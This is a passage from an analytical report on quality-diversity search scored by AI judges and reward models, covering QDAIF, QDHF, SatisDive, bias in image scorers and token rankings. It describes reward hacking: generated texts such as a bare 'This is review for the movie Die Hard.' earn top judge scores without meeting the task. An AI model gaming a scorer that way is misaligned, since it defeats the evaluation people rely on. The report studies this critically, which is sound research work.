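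The larger experiment had two axes, sentiment and whether the review focused on the film's characters, which made 400 cells. Over five seeds (repeats with different random numbers), QDAIF reached a mean QD score of 135.98 (standard error 7.06). The baseline reached 41.97 (standard error 0.92). The post describes this baseline as sampling from a fixed prompt with three hand-written reviews, but later as a search for fitness alone. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the maximum possible score is 400. The post gives no coverage figure, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from filling more cells and how much from better scores.

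In a run with the sentiment axis alone, the search produced this text for cell 19 of 20, at the positive end:

"This is review for the movie Die Hard."

That is the entire text, and it contains no opinion of the film or detail from it. Aleph Alpha presents it as an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

The scorer measures closeness to a phrase that names a review. A real review discusses the hostages, the skyscraper and Bruce Willis, all of which can move its embedding away from the phrase. The highest-scoring text is therefore the phrase itself, with a similarity of exactly 1. The sentence's position on the sentiment axis is also wrong. It is neutral, but the judge's only options were "positive" and "negative", and it gave "positive" a much higher probability.

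On a heatmap, this text looks like any other filled cell at the positive end. A reader would naturally conclude that the scorer gives high scores to enthusiastic reviews, but this text is neither enthusiastic nor a review. The heatmap shows only a score and a position, and both came from models that were wrong about the text, so the mistake becomes obvious only when someone reads the elite itself.

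### Opinions and stories

In the final version, the judge's yes-or-no question replaced the similarity score. Bradley and colleagues compared the two scorers on opinions, using four variants of the search, and had people rate five elites from each run on a quality scale of 1 to 5. The average ratings for the four variants were 1.3, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.3 with the embedding scorer, and 1.7, 3.2, 4.3 and 3.7 with the judge. The samples were small, but the judge did better with every variant.

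The Die Hard problem remained. When the search for opinions started without hand-written examples, all the elites that people rated in one run repeated phrases like "Here is a random opinion piece", copied from the generator's prompt. A story at the romance end of the genre map scored 0.99 and opens by calling itself "suspenseful and exciting". Another text summarises a spy plot and ends with "The Spy Who Came In From the Cold, by John le Carré". It also scored 0.99, even though the judge's instructions count titles as a fault. It is hard to tell from single texts whether the self-praise or the famous title raised the score. To find out, one would have to delete them and score the texts again.

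In the middle of the sentiment map, a contradictory text can land in the same cell as a neutral one, because position depends only on the balance between "positive" and "negative". One elite there, which scored 0.99, begins with a sentence in which the writer claims both to like vegetables and not to like them.

Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four baselines, each run with five seeds:

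- a fixed prompt with the three hand-written examples
- the same prompt with the examples in shuffled order
- a random search that adds every new text to the pool of examples
- a quality-only search that keeps the 100 highest-scoring texts as its pool

The judge placed every method's texts on the map and scored them. Each run produced 2,000 texts, though the appendix gives 5,000 for maps with two axes. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four baselines on opinions, story genre, happy versus tragic endings, and a 10×10 map that combined genre and ending. Most of these scores appear only in plots, but in a side experiment standard QDAIF averaged 84.09 out of a possible 100 on the 10×10 map.

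The quality-only search did not clearly beat the fixed prompts, and its texts became repetitive. A search for novelty on the judge's axes, with a minimum quality of 0.8, did better. On the 10×10 map its results eventually came within QDAIF's range, although they varied more between seeds.

High QD scores did not guarantee that the stories met the brief. Bradley and colleagues tried five other story axes, with one run each. The highest QD score, 19.6 out of 20, was for an axis from a heroic spy to a heroic politician. Some of those stories neglected whichever character wasn't the hero, although the quality question requires both. The lowest, 12.7, was for poetic versus formal tone, where many poetic cells stayed empty and the rest scored poorly. The judge may be biased against poetic stories, but the generator may also be bad at writing them. One poetic elite, which scored 0.12, is a list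 of phrases such as "a walk of memories, a walk of grace" with no story.

### Six raters and 140 texts

The human study covered 28 experiments, including the four with embedding scores. For each experiment, Bradley and colleagues took the run with the median QD score and chose five elites spread along the axis. Six raters, drawn from the co-authors and their colleagues, read the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two raters scored each text from 1 to 5 for flow, plot, repetition and relevance, and put it in one of three categories, such as horror, romance or neither.

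The two raters' quality scores differed by 0.9 points on average. The raters agreed on the category 73% of the time, and the judge agreed with a given rater equally often. Random labels would agree about a third of the time. When both raters chose the same category, the judge matched them 82% of the time, or 95% when that category was not "neither". Disagreement was most common for texts between the extremes. These results are good evidence that the judge can sort texts into three broad groups. They are little evidence that it can distinguish the 20 cells, because the comparison merged nine cells into one group at each end.

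Texts that the judge scored higher for quality generally got higher human ratings, but the relationship disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. This is a serious weakness for an elite map because the search pushes texts towards that range. If two elites score 0.996 and 0.999, the difference is no reason to expect people to prefer the second.

Bradley and colleagues also calculated a human QD score. They added up the mean ratings for each category that raters found in a set of five texts, then scaled the total to a maximum of 1. The table gives averages over opinions, story genre and story ending.

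| Method | Human QD score | Mean quality rating | Judge agrees with rater on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |
| Quality-only search | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |
| QDAIF without hand-written examples | 0.383 | 2.23 | 60% |

QDAIF clearly beat the fixed prompt on the judge's scores, but the two were level on human ratings, with the fixed prompt's texts slightly better on average. The results vary a lot by task. On opinions, the fixed prompt got a perfect 1.000 and QDAIF got 0.617, while on story endings QDAIF led by 0.933 to 0.650. The study may have slightly favoured the baselines, because raters saw the text from the nearest filled cell when a chosen cell was empty, but the human ratings still don't confirm QDAIF's advantage.

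The last row is more worrying because removing the hand-written examples halved the human QD score but made no statistically distinguishable difference to the judge's. The judge's QD score also did not reflect the improvement when Bradley and colleagues used larger generators for the genre task. The mean human rating rose from 3.43 with 13 billion parameters to 4.03 with 70 billion, while the judge's QD score ended slightly lower.

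### Poems written, sorted and graded by GPT-4

The poetry map had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones. GPT-4 chose the closest genre and tone for each poem and rated its quality from 1 to 10. It also made new poems by rewriting an elite in a different genre and tone. Each run produced 200 poems, and each method had three runs.

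QDAIF reached a mean QD score of 130 out of 250 (95% confidence interval 118 to 145), compared with 99 (72 to 117) for rewriting the same starting poem every time and 76 (67 to 85) for asking 200 times for a poem of "very high, award winning quality". If a typical elite scored about 8, as many of the published examples did, then 130 points correspond to about 16 filled cells and 76 to nine or ten, so most of the gap is probably due to coverage. Bradley and colleagues report $p\le0.05$ for QDAIF's advantage. With three runs per method, 0.05 is the lowest value that a one-sided rank test can give.

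The prompts in the weakest baseline didn't mention genre or tone. When Bradley and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 directly for a poem in a random genre and tone each time, it did about as well as a version of QDAIF given the same targets, and both easily filled all 25 cells. Direct requests can therefore be a strong baseline, but the result depends on the model. The search had done better than direct requests with a version of GPT-4 from a few months earlier. QDAIF without targets left limerick cells empty. Direct requests filled them, so the search had failed to find poems that GPT-4 could write.

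GPT-4's labels were sometimes wrong. One published "sonnet" has three lines, and several "hymns" have five-line verses because the program had asked for limericks. Except among the haiku, higher-rated poems also tended to be longer. Repeated ratings of the same poem never differed by more than a point, but this consistency doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. The human study did not include the poems.

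When one model writes the texts, sorts them into cells and rates them, the same mistake can affect all three steps. For example, a model that wrongly treats any cheerful rhyme as a limerick will write cheerful rhymes when asked for limericks, place them in the limerick cells and rate them as good examples. The map will look complete, and nothing inside the loop can reveal the mistake. GPT-4 sometimes gave a poem a different label from its target, which exposes some inconsistencies but not errors that its writing and judging share. Using GPT-3.5 as the generator and GPT-4 as the judge gave similar results, though both models come from OpenAI. For opinions and stories, the generator and the judge were different models, but they were trained on the same body of text.

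QDAIF uses the judge's scores to choose which texts to keep, so a high QD score from the same judge mainly shows that the search worked as intended. This matters most for claims that one method produces better texts than another.

Who wrote the texts matters less when studying the judge itself, though the generator still limits the map to the kinds of text it tends to write. A bigger problem is that the same model assigns both the score and the position. If a map shows higher quality towards the romance end, the judge may favour romance, or flowery vocabulary may be raising both the quality score and the romance rating. Axes that a program can calculate, such as length, avoid this problem. Another option is to learn the axes from people, as *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2024) does.

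### Evolving the prompt instead of the text

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) separates these jobs more cleanly. Its method, QD-LLM, uses Llama-3-70B as the main generator and GPT-4 as the judge for creative writing. The score is a weighted sum of GPT-4's ratings for coherence (0.4), fluency (0.3) and relevance (0.3). GPT-4 does not place the texts in the behaviour space. Two of the axes come from sentence embeddings reduced with UMAP, and the other three are calculated measures of sentiment, formality and readability.

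QD-LLM also changes how new texts are generated. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers. QD-LLM puts eight extra lists of 4,096 numbers each in front of the task and evolves those numbers while the generator's weights stay fixed. Each cell stores a text and the numbers that produced it. The search makes new versions of the numbers by adding random noise, blending the numbers of two parents, or testing small changes to see which ones move the text towards a neglected part of the map. It uses the median of three evaluations and rescores a tenth of the elites as it runs, so a text is less likely to keep its cell because of one lucky rating.

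Guo and colleagues tested QD-LLM on 300 story prompts with 30 runs. They report a QD score of 63.3, compared with 44.8 for QDAIF, and coverage of 52%, compared with 37%. Both figures are about 41% higher, so the average score per filled cell is almost identical. On these numbers, QD-LLM finds more kinds of story, but the stories are no better on average. If QDAIF searched on its own judge-supplied axes and Guo and colleagues measured its coverage on theirs, some of the gap would come from that mismatch.

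Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with 300 human annotations, and that agreement between annotators was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance. They don't say who the annotators were or whether the texts included elites, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's scores still track human opinion at the top of the range, where agreement broke down for QDAIF. They also report no human ratings of the finished archives, so the claim that QD-LLM beats QDAIF on stories rests only on automatic measures.

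## Images scored for quality and arranged by human similarity judgements

A map of images can only show how the score varies along its axes. If someone maps pictures of a bear in a national park by brightness and by the size of the bear, the map can show whether large bears score higher than small ones, but not whether rocky landscapes score higher than green ones. Because the search keeps the highest-scoring image in each cell, whichever landscape scores best will tend to spread over the whole map. Landscape isn't one of the axes, so a reader can only notice this by looking at the pictures.

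Useful axes for images are hard to write down. A program can count the words in a text, but no simple formula measures how two photographs differ in mood or composition. People can usually say which of two pictures is more like a third, though, and *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, by Ding and colleagues, presents a method called QDHF that turns these judgements into axes.

### Three images at a time

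An evaluator sees a reference image $x_1$ and two others, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and picks the one that is more like the reference. CLIP, the caption-matching network behind CLIP-IQA, converts each image into 512 numbers. A projection then reduces these to two numbers, each a weighted sum of the 512, which give the image's position $z$ on the map. Training adjusts the weights until the positions agree with the answers. If the evaluator picked $x_2$, training lowers the contrastive loss

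$$L=\max\big(0,\; m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two positions and $m$ is a fixed margin. Take a margin of 1. If $x_2$ lies 2 units from the reference and $x_3$ lies 2.5 units away, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls $x_2$ closer and pushes $x_3$ away. Once $x_3$ is at least 1 unit farther away than $x_2$, the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect.

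The loss depends only on distances. If $D$ is straight-line distance, rotating or flipping the whole map does not change the loss, so the answers cannot determine the map's orientation. In one of the tests by Ding and colleagues, the items were robots in a maze, and the learned map was a rotated copy of the maze. A learned axis therefore has no predefined label and need not correspond to any single property. Rotating the map under a fixed square grid also changes which images share a cell.

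The first images in a search are random, and they may not differ in the same ways as the good images found later. QDHF therefore trains the projection at the start of the search and retrains it after 10%, 25% and 50% of the rounds, using a quarter of the answers each time. After each update, it places the existing images on the revised map.

Ding and colleagues first tested the method on problems where they knew the right axes. One was a robot arm with ten joints, mapped by the position of its tip. A program answered 1,000 similarity questions using the true positions. A search with the true axes filled 79.5% of the cells. The QDHF search reached 77.3% at some point, but the solutions in its final archive covered only 59.9%. In the maze, a search with the true axes filled 52.6% of the cells. The QDHF search, with 200 answers, reached 51.3%, but its final archive covered only 27.2%. The search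 found most of the possible positions, but the learned map put different positions in the same cell and kept only one of them, so the final map doesn't show those differences.

Retraining helped a good deal with the arm, where learning the axes only once, before the search, gave a final coverage of 34.1%. Making 5% of the answers wrong had little effect, but making 20% wrong lowered the final coverage to 37.9%.

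### Bears, astronauts and city centres

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a grid of random numbers into a picture that fits a prompt. The search varied the grid's 16,384 numbers and placed the resulting pictures on a map of 400 cells. The fitness function was the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

The 10,000 similarity judgements used in the search came not from people but from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of about 20,000 image triplets. The axes therefore reflect human judgement only as far as DreamSim predicts it for the images in the search.

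For comparison, Ding and colleagues generated 2,000 random pictures per prompt and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. They report that QDHF also generated 2,000, but the settings they list (200 rounds of five pictures) give only 1,000. The table shows averages over 100 prompts that each describe a single subject. For the human ratings, 50 people per prompt compared two sets of 16 pictures without knowing where each set came from. The remaining votes were "cannot determine".

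| | Best random pictures | QDHF |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 67.64 | 68.47 |
| Average DreamSim distance between pictures | 0.405 | 0.517 |
| People who preferred the set | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| People who found the set more diverse | 24.8% | 66.7% |

The DreamSim distance is weak evidence because DreamSim also supplied the similarity judgements that shaped the axes. The human ratings don't have that problem, but the comparison may overstate the benefit of the search. The random pictures were chosen only for their high scores, while the QDHF pictures were sampled evenly from across the archive, and this could explain some of the difference in diversity. Ding and colleagues could have separated the effect of the search from the effect of the selection by placing the 2,000 random pictures on the learned map and keeping the best one in each cell.

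For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found the QDHF set more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set. For "an image of urban downtown", the archive contained day and night scenes but little other visible variety. Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim does not generalise well to cityscapes. If so, the lack of variety on that map comes from the model that supplied the axes and is not evidence about the scorer.

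In the bear example, the animals get smaller along the horizontal axis while the scenery changes from land to water, so a rise in score in that direction could come from either change. The score and the position may also be related because both are based on CLIP. If both use the same CLIP network, then for an image with features $y$ and a prompt with features $t$, each scaled to length 1, the score is proportional to $t\cdot y$ and each coordinate is $w\cdot y$ for some learned weights $w$. If $w$ and $t$ point partly in the same direction, the score will tend to rise along that axis even when viewers would notice nothing that explains the rise. QDAIF has a similar weakness because its judge model assigns both the score and the position.

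### Another way to use the answers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, propose a closely related method. The evaluator sees three items and names both the most similar pair and the most different pair. If these are $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_1,x_3)$, the method treats the answer as a Bradley-Terry choice between pairs:

$$P=\sigma\big(\lambda\,[\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)-\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_3)]\big),$$

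where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a measure of similarity and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the prediction responds to a difference. Training makes the recorded answers more probable. This is the reward-model loss from the start of the report, with the similarity of a pair in place of the score of a response. Unlike the QDHF loss, it never drops to exactly zero, so every answer keeps some influence. Wang and colleagues report that it worked better than the QDHF loss in their experiments.

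The similarity measure was the angle between two items' positions as seen from the origin. This measure ignores each item's distance from the origin, so two items that training treats as identical could still land in different cells of a grid.

The experiments used simulated walking robots, and the true axes were the share of time each foot touched the ground, as in the six-legged robot study by Cully and colleagues. A program answered the questions for 25,000 triplets. In both papers, programs or models supplied the answers, which allows clean measurements. But people get tired, disagree and notice different things, and their errors are unlikely to be as random as the flipped answers in the QDHF test.

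### More axes and more landscapes

Two axes cannot capture every difference between images, but adding axes soon becomes impractical. With 20 ranges per axis, two axes give 400 cells and ten axes give about 10 trillion. Researchers can instead fix the number of cells, for example by choosing 10,000 centre points and assigning each image to the nearest one. With many axes, each cell then covers a very large region.

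Large cells worsen a problem called distortion, in which a large part of the possible solutions maps to a small region of the behaviour space. Hikers dressed for warm weather may be easy to generate, for instance, while hikers dressed for snow are rare. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, studied what this does to CMA-MAE, a strong successor to MAP-Elites. CMA-MAE samples new solutions from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that improve the archive most. The improvement from a solution $\theta$ is

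$$\Delta(\theta)=f(\theta)-d(\theta),$$

where $f$ is the score and $d$ is a "discount" stored for the solution's cell. The discount starts at the lowest possible score and rises gradually as the search finds good solutions there. Suppose it starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new score. A solution that scores 90 raises it to 9, and a later one that scores 100 counts as an improvement of 91. As the discount rises, other cells become more attractive.

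This works only if the new solutions land in different cells. If they all land in one cell, they get the same discount, which then cannot guide the search towards unexplored regions. On a benchmark with ten axes and 10,000 cells, CMA-MAE generated 540 solutions per round, but these eventually landed in only about 30 cells.

Discount Model Search replaces the stored values with a small neural network that predicts the discount at every point of the behaviour space. Two solutions in the same cell can therefore have slightly different discounts. The one nearer an unexplored area usually has the lower discount and so the larger improvement. The network tended to predict high values for areas without training data, which would have kept the search away from them. Tjanaka and colleagues fixed this by also training it to predict the lowest possible score at the centres of empty cells. On the ten-axis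 benchmark, the method filled 89% of the cells, compared with 7% for CMA-MAE and 2% for basic MAP-Elites.

The method also lets a researcher define the behaviour space by example. Tjanaka and colleagues used each of 10,000 landscape photographs as the centre of a cell. The StyleGAN3 network generated faces, and CLIP assigned each face to the landscape it matched best. Faces scored higher when they matched the prompt "A photo of the face of a hiker". The finished archive included people in thick jackets beside mountains and people in light clothes beside beaches.

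Discount Model Search filled only 3.77% of these cells, with 377 faces, and CMA-MAE filled 1.56%. Two versions of MAP-Elites filled more, but they used starting numbers far outside the range StyleGAN3 was trained on and received very large score penalties.

It is hard to tell from the map what the scorer rates highly, partly because over 96% of the map is empty. The score also included a bonus for how well each face matched its own landscape, so the fitness function differed from cell to cell. A beach cell may score higher than a mountain cell only because it is easier to make a face that CLIP matches with a beach.

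### What a caption score leaves out

In an earlier experiment with generated faces, *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) used CLIP for both the fitness function and the two axes. Fitness measured how well a face matched the prompt "Elon Musk with short hair." The axes measured how well it matched "A person with red hair." and "A man with blue eyes."

Because StyleGAN and CLIP are both neural networks, a program can calculate how a small change to each of the face's starting numbers would affect the score and both axes. These calculations give three gradients, which are directions of steepest increase. The search makes a new face by adding a weighted mixture of the three to the old one:

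$$\theta'=\theta+c_0\nabla f+c_1\nabla m_1+c_2\nabla m_2,$$

where $f$ is the score and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the axes. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ determine which way the face moves on the map, and $c_0$ determines how strongly the step favours a higher score. The method learns which mixtures improve the archive.

After 10,000 rounds, the best version of the gradient search had filled 30.7% of the cells, compared with 26.2% for the best search without gradients and 23.2% for MAP-Elites. Its QD score, divided by the number of cells in the archive, was 21.8, compared with 19.0 and 13.9. Dividing these scores by the fraction of cells filled gives an average per filled cell of about 71 for the gradient search, 72 for the best search without gradients and 60 for MAP-Elites, so the gradients helped mainly by filling more cells.

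None of these scores measures a preference, because CLIP learned from images and their captions, without people comparing two pictures of the same person and choosing the better one. A high score means that a picture matches a sentence. A sharp, well-composed photograph and a clumsy one can match the same caption equally well, and CLIP's training did not directly teach it to score them differently. In the face experiment, small changes to the search settings produced many unrealistic images with visible artefacts. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest keeping the search within a fixed distance of the centre of StyleGAN's range, a constraint that does not depend on using the caption score to detect bad pictures.

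A caption is also an imprecise way to define an axis, because an image can match "A man with blue eyes" better by having bluer eyes or a face that looks more like a man's. Fontaine and Nikolaidis would have liked to use age as an axis, but they note that CLIP does not measure such abstract concepts.

The CLIP score is imperfect even as a measure of whether a picture fits its prompt. In the QDHF experiment, Ding and colleagues also tried prompts with two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock". Stable Diffusion often made the car red as well, and such pictures could still score highly. The average CLIP scores were nearly equal, at 71.77 for QDHF and 71.58 for the best random pictures, but people judged the QDHF set more accurate in 52.8% of votes and the other set in 40.6%.

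### Varied images above a reward floor

Image reward models learn from people's choices between pictures. PickScore learned from the choices of users who typed a prompt into an online tool and picked the generated image they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated images for how well they fitted the prompt, how realistic they were and whether they were harmless, then ranked the images for each prompt by overall quality. For HPS, annotators also ranked groups of images, but with instructions to put image quality ahead of fit with the prompt. A high score can therefore mean slightly different things in the three models.

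In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) use models of this kind to generate sets of four varied images. Unlike MAP-Elites, their method, SatisDive, only tries to make every image good enough and then pushes the images apart. It does not divide the space into cells or produce a map.

A simpler method would add up the rewards and a bonus for diversity. One strange, low-scoring image could then raise the total by being very different from the others. SatisDive avoids this by making an image's contribution to diversity depend on its reward. At several steps while the images form, it predicts how each will turn out, scores the prediction $r_k$, and sets a cutoff $\tau$ at a fixed distance $\Delta$ below the best score in the set. Each image then gets a weight

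$$q_k=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_k-\tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the spread of the scores. The method adjusts the images to lower

$$-\sum_k\log q_k+\log\!\left(1+e^{(\delta-D)/\beta_d}\right),\qquad D=\frac{\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j\,d_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the visual difference between two images, $\delta$ is the target for diversity and $\beta_d$ sets how gradually the diversity penalty changes. Suppose three of the images score 1.5, 1.4 and 0.4, with $\Delta=0.3$ and $\beta=0.4$. The cutoff is 1.2, and the weights are 0.68, 0.62 and 0.12. The difference between the two good images counts about five times as much as the difference between the best image and the poor one. The poor image, meanwhile, gets the strongest push towards a higher reward. If it still shows no sign of reaching the cutoff late in the process, SatisDive replaces it with a copy of a better one,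 which then develops differently.

Zhai and colleagues compared SatisDive with several other methods. NegToMe pushes images apart and ignores the reward. FK steering and VASR repeatedly copy high-scoring candidates and drop low-scoring ones. The table shows results for the image generator SANA, with ImageReward as the reward model and $\Delta=0.3$ for SatisDive. The floor was 1.19, the generator's median score over all prompts. HPSv3, a later version of HPS, was not used to generate these images.

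| Method | Lowest reward in the set | Average DreamSim distance | Images above the floor | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA alone | 0.41 | 0.706 | 50.0% | 7.53 |
| NegToMe | −0.29 | 0.879 | 38.0% | 5.98 |
| FK steering | 1.06 | 0.254 | 62.5% | 7.98 |
| VASR | 1.23 | 0.046 | 65.1% | 8.01 |
| SatisDive | 1.29 | 0.591 | 73.5% | 7.74 |

SatisDive had the highest minimum reward and kept most of the original variety, while VASR returned four nearly identical images. Zhai and colleagues found that, at equal diversity, SatisDive's minimum reward was up to 0.70 higher than FK steering's on SANA. On another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv3 as the reward model, it was up to 0.43 higher.

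SatisDive beat FK steering and VASR on ImageReward, the model it was optimising, but trailed both on HPSv3 and on PickScore (21.97 against 22.06 and 22.09). Some of its gain on ImageReward may therefore be specific to that model. The held-out scorers also have biases, so human ratings of the finished sets would be a better test.

"Above a reward floor" also describes what SatisDive aims for more than what it achieves. On FLUX.1-dev, only 55.2% of its images were above the floor, compared with 50.0% for the generator alone, and the confidence intervals overlap. During generation, SatisDive uses the cutoff $\tau$, which depends on the best image in the set, so if that image is poor, all four images can pass the cutoff and still be below the floor.

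The relative cutoff does have the advantage that a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect what SatisDive does, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt shifts $r_k$ and $\tau$ equally. The zero point does affect the percentage above the floor, because the floor is the same for all prompts.

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether capping the reward at the floor would produce enough variety. When they did this in DAS, another method that steers towards high scores, the average distance between its images rose only from 0.016 to 0.066. The objective needed a separate term for variety, and the cells serve that purpose in MAP-Elites.

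### The people in the pictures

Reward models can also favour properties that the axes of the behaviour space don't represent. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested whether image scores depend on the race and gender of the person shown. They call all their scorers reward models, but only PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on human preferences. CLIP and VQAScore measure how well an image matches a text, and an aesthetic predictor scores the image without its prompt.

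For one part of the study, Abdel Magid and colleagues used sets of images that were matched as closely as possible except for the race or gender of the person shown. They standardised the scores and fitted

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. The last coefficient allows the effect of race to differ between men and women. They also ranked the images within each matched set. This is close to an average map with race and gender as its axes, but with the rest of the picture held nearly constant.

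HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked photographs of Black people last. VQAScore gave images of White people higher scores than images of Black people when the description was positive, and lower scores when it was negative. When the prompts named occupations, scores also correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that the scorers reward images for resembling the usual members of an occupation, which is unrelated to image quality.

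In another part of the study, they adjusted the random starting numbers of three image generators to raise the scores, and the effects were much more visible. With prompts that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", optimising for ImageReward or HPS changed the apparent race of many subjects. Afterwards, a classifier labelled the subjects as White in more than 80% of the images that had originally shown Black people. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of images labelled female into images labelled male. Optimising for CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, did the same to more than 26%, so preference training is not necessary for this kind of drift.

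Optimising for PickScore caused a different problem, increasing the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These figures depend on the generators as well as the scorer, because an optimiser can only find changes that the generator makes easy. The comparison of matched images is better evidence about the scores themselves.

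It is not clear how much of the bias comes from the people who made the choices. PickScore and HPS both started from CLIP, so some of the bias may come from the images and captions CLIP was trained on. The annotators also saw only images that existing generators had produced.

A map of ImageReward's scores for images of doctors, arranged by lighting and camera angle, could easily have a White man in almost every cell. The map would show how lighting affects the score, but not the bias towards White men. Axes learned from human similarity judgements would help only if those judgements separated people by race and gender strongly enough to put them in different cells. If the researcher adds depicted race and gender as axes, the archive keeps a separate elite for each group, and the map shows the differences in score between groups.

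## One-word answers scored exhaustively by ten reward models

A search for varied images or stories can miss the highest-scoring item of a given kind. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this problem by limiting each answer to a single token. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the tokens by score.

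They did this with ten publicly available reward models. Each started from an existing language model, called its base model. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from members of Meta's Llama 3 family. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, in January 2025. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

The Llama vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma vocabulary about 256,000. Both include whole words, parts of words, text in many languages, emoji and fragments of computer code. Scoring every token removes search error, so an empty cell on a map of the results means that no token belongs there. The arbitrary constant in a prompt's scores doesn't affect comparisons between tokens, since they all answer the same prompt.

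Scoring every possible answer limits the method to a very small space, since Gemma's vocabulary already allows about 65 billion two-token answers. The ranking even omits single words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. Reward models also learn mainly from responses of a sentence or more, so a bare token is an unusual input. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how these rankings relate to what a reward model does when it is used to train a chatbot.

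### "Love" and "freedom"

Two of the models came from the same developer. One started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the other from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The table lists the nine highest-scoring words for each model, giving each word the highest score among its spellings.

| Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4.594 | freedom | 3.359 |
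| felicity | 4.469 | love | 3.250 |
| sonder | 4.219 | life | 3.203 |
| wonder | 4.188 | connection | 2.969 |
| hope | 4.156 | imagination | 2.844 |
| bliss | 3.922 | opportunity | 2.641 |
| joy | 3.922 | unity | 2.438 |
| miraculous | 3.875 | loyalty | 2.359 |
| miracle | 3.859 | discovery | 2.266 |

("Sonder" is a word that the writer John Koenig invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

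Christian and colleagues describe the Llama-based model's list as more individualistic and the Gemma-based model's as more about feeling and connection. The order of the top two words is weak evidence for this. The Llama-based model scores "freedom" only 0.109 points above "LOVE", which corresponds to a 53% chance that a judge would choose "freedom". Capital letters have a larger effect, since "LOVE" scores 0.969 points more than "love", a 72% chance. If both words are in lower case, "freedom" leads by 1.078 points, or 75%. The rest of the lists provides better evidence, since "freedom" and "opportunity" are both missing from the Gemma-based model's top words.

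The bottom of the Gemma-based model's ranking consists mostly of words for violence and cruelty, such as "murderers", and racial, homophobic and ableist slurs. It also includes a plural noun for Black people and, oddly, "pathologist". In the Llama-based model, the lowest score (−11.438) belongs to ".assertFalse", a piece of computer code, and the second lowest (−11.312) to "homosexuals". Most of the other tokens near the bottom are also code.

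Part of this contrast comes from the models' different vocabularies, and their lowest-scoring answers are more alike than they appear in the full rankings. Christian and colleagues also published rankings limited to tokens that both vocabularies contain. There, the bottom of the Llama-based model's list still has some code symbols, but it also has "murderers", "shootings", "lesbians" and several words for rape.

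### Scale, skew and similarity

The ten models use very different scales. Their mean scores over the shared tokens range from −30.4 to 16.6, and the variance ranges from less than 0.001 to 12.0. The means can't be compared, because the zero point is arbitrary. The variances would be comparable if every model had learned from pairwise choices alone, since a one-point gap would then mean the same thing in each. But some were built differently, such as ArmoRM, which combines separate scores for several qualities. Comparisons between models therefore have to use ranks.

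All ten distributions have a positive skew, from 0.07 to 1.76. Most tokens get low scores and a few get much higher ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could be appropriate, because training pushes a chatbot towards the highest scores, where fine distinctions matter most. A simpler explanation is that very few tokens are sensible answers to the question, so any competent scorer would give most of the vocabulary a low score. The skew also appears when the question asks for the worst thing ever, as this explanation predicts.

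For each pair of models, Christian and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the correlations were positive, but they varied a lot. The researchers then used a regression to test whether two models' rankings were more similar when the models shared a base model, shared a developer, were closer in size or were closer on RewardBench.

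Each predictor worked on its own, but when they were combined, only closeness on RewardBench was clearly significant ($p<0.0001$); the shared base model was borderline ($p<0.10$). The best-fitting regression kept these two, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05, and explained 80% of the variation. Christian and colleagues concluded from this that the base model affects the ranking beyond what benchmark performance explains.

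That is a lot to infer from ten models. The three largest Gemma-based models were ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and the three based on Llama 3.1 were 10th, 11th and 12th. Models close together on the leaderboard therefore tended to share a base model and a size, so no regression can cleanly separate the effects of rank, base model and size. The 45 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in nine of them.

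### Sentiment and word frequency as axes

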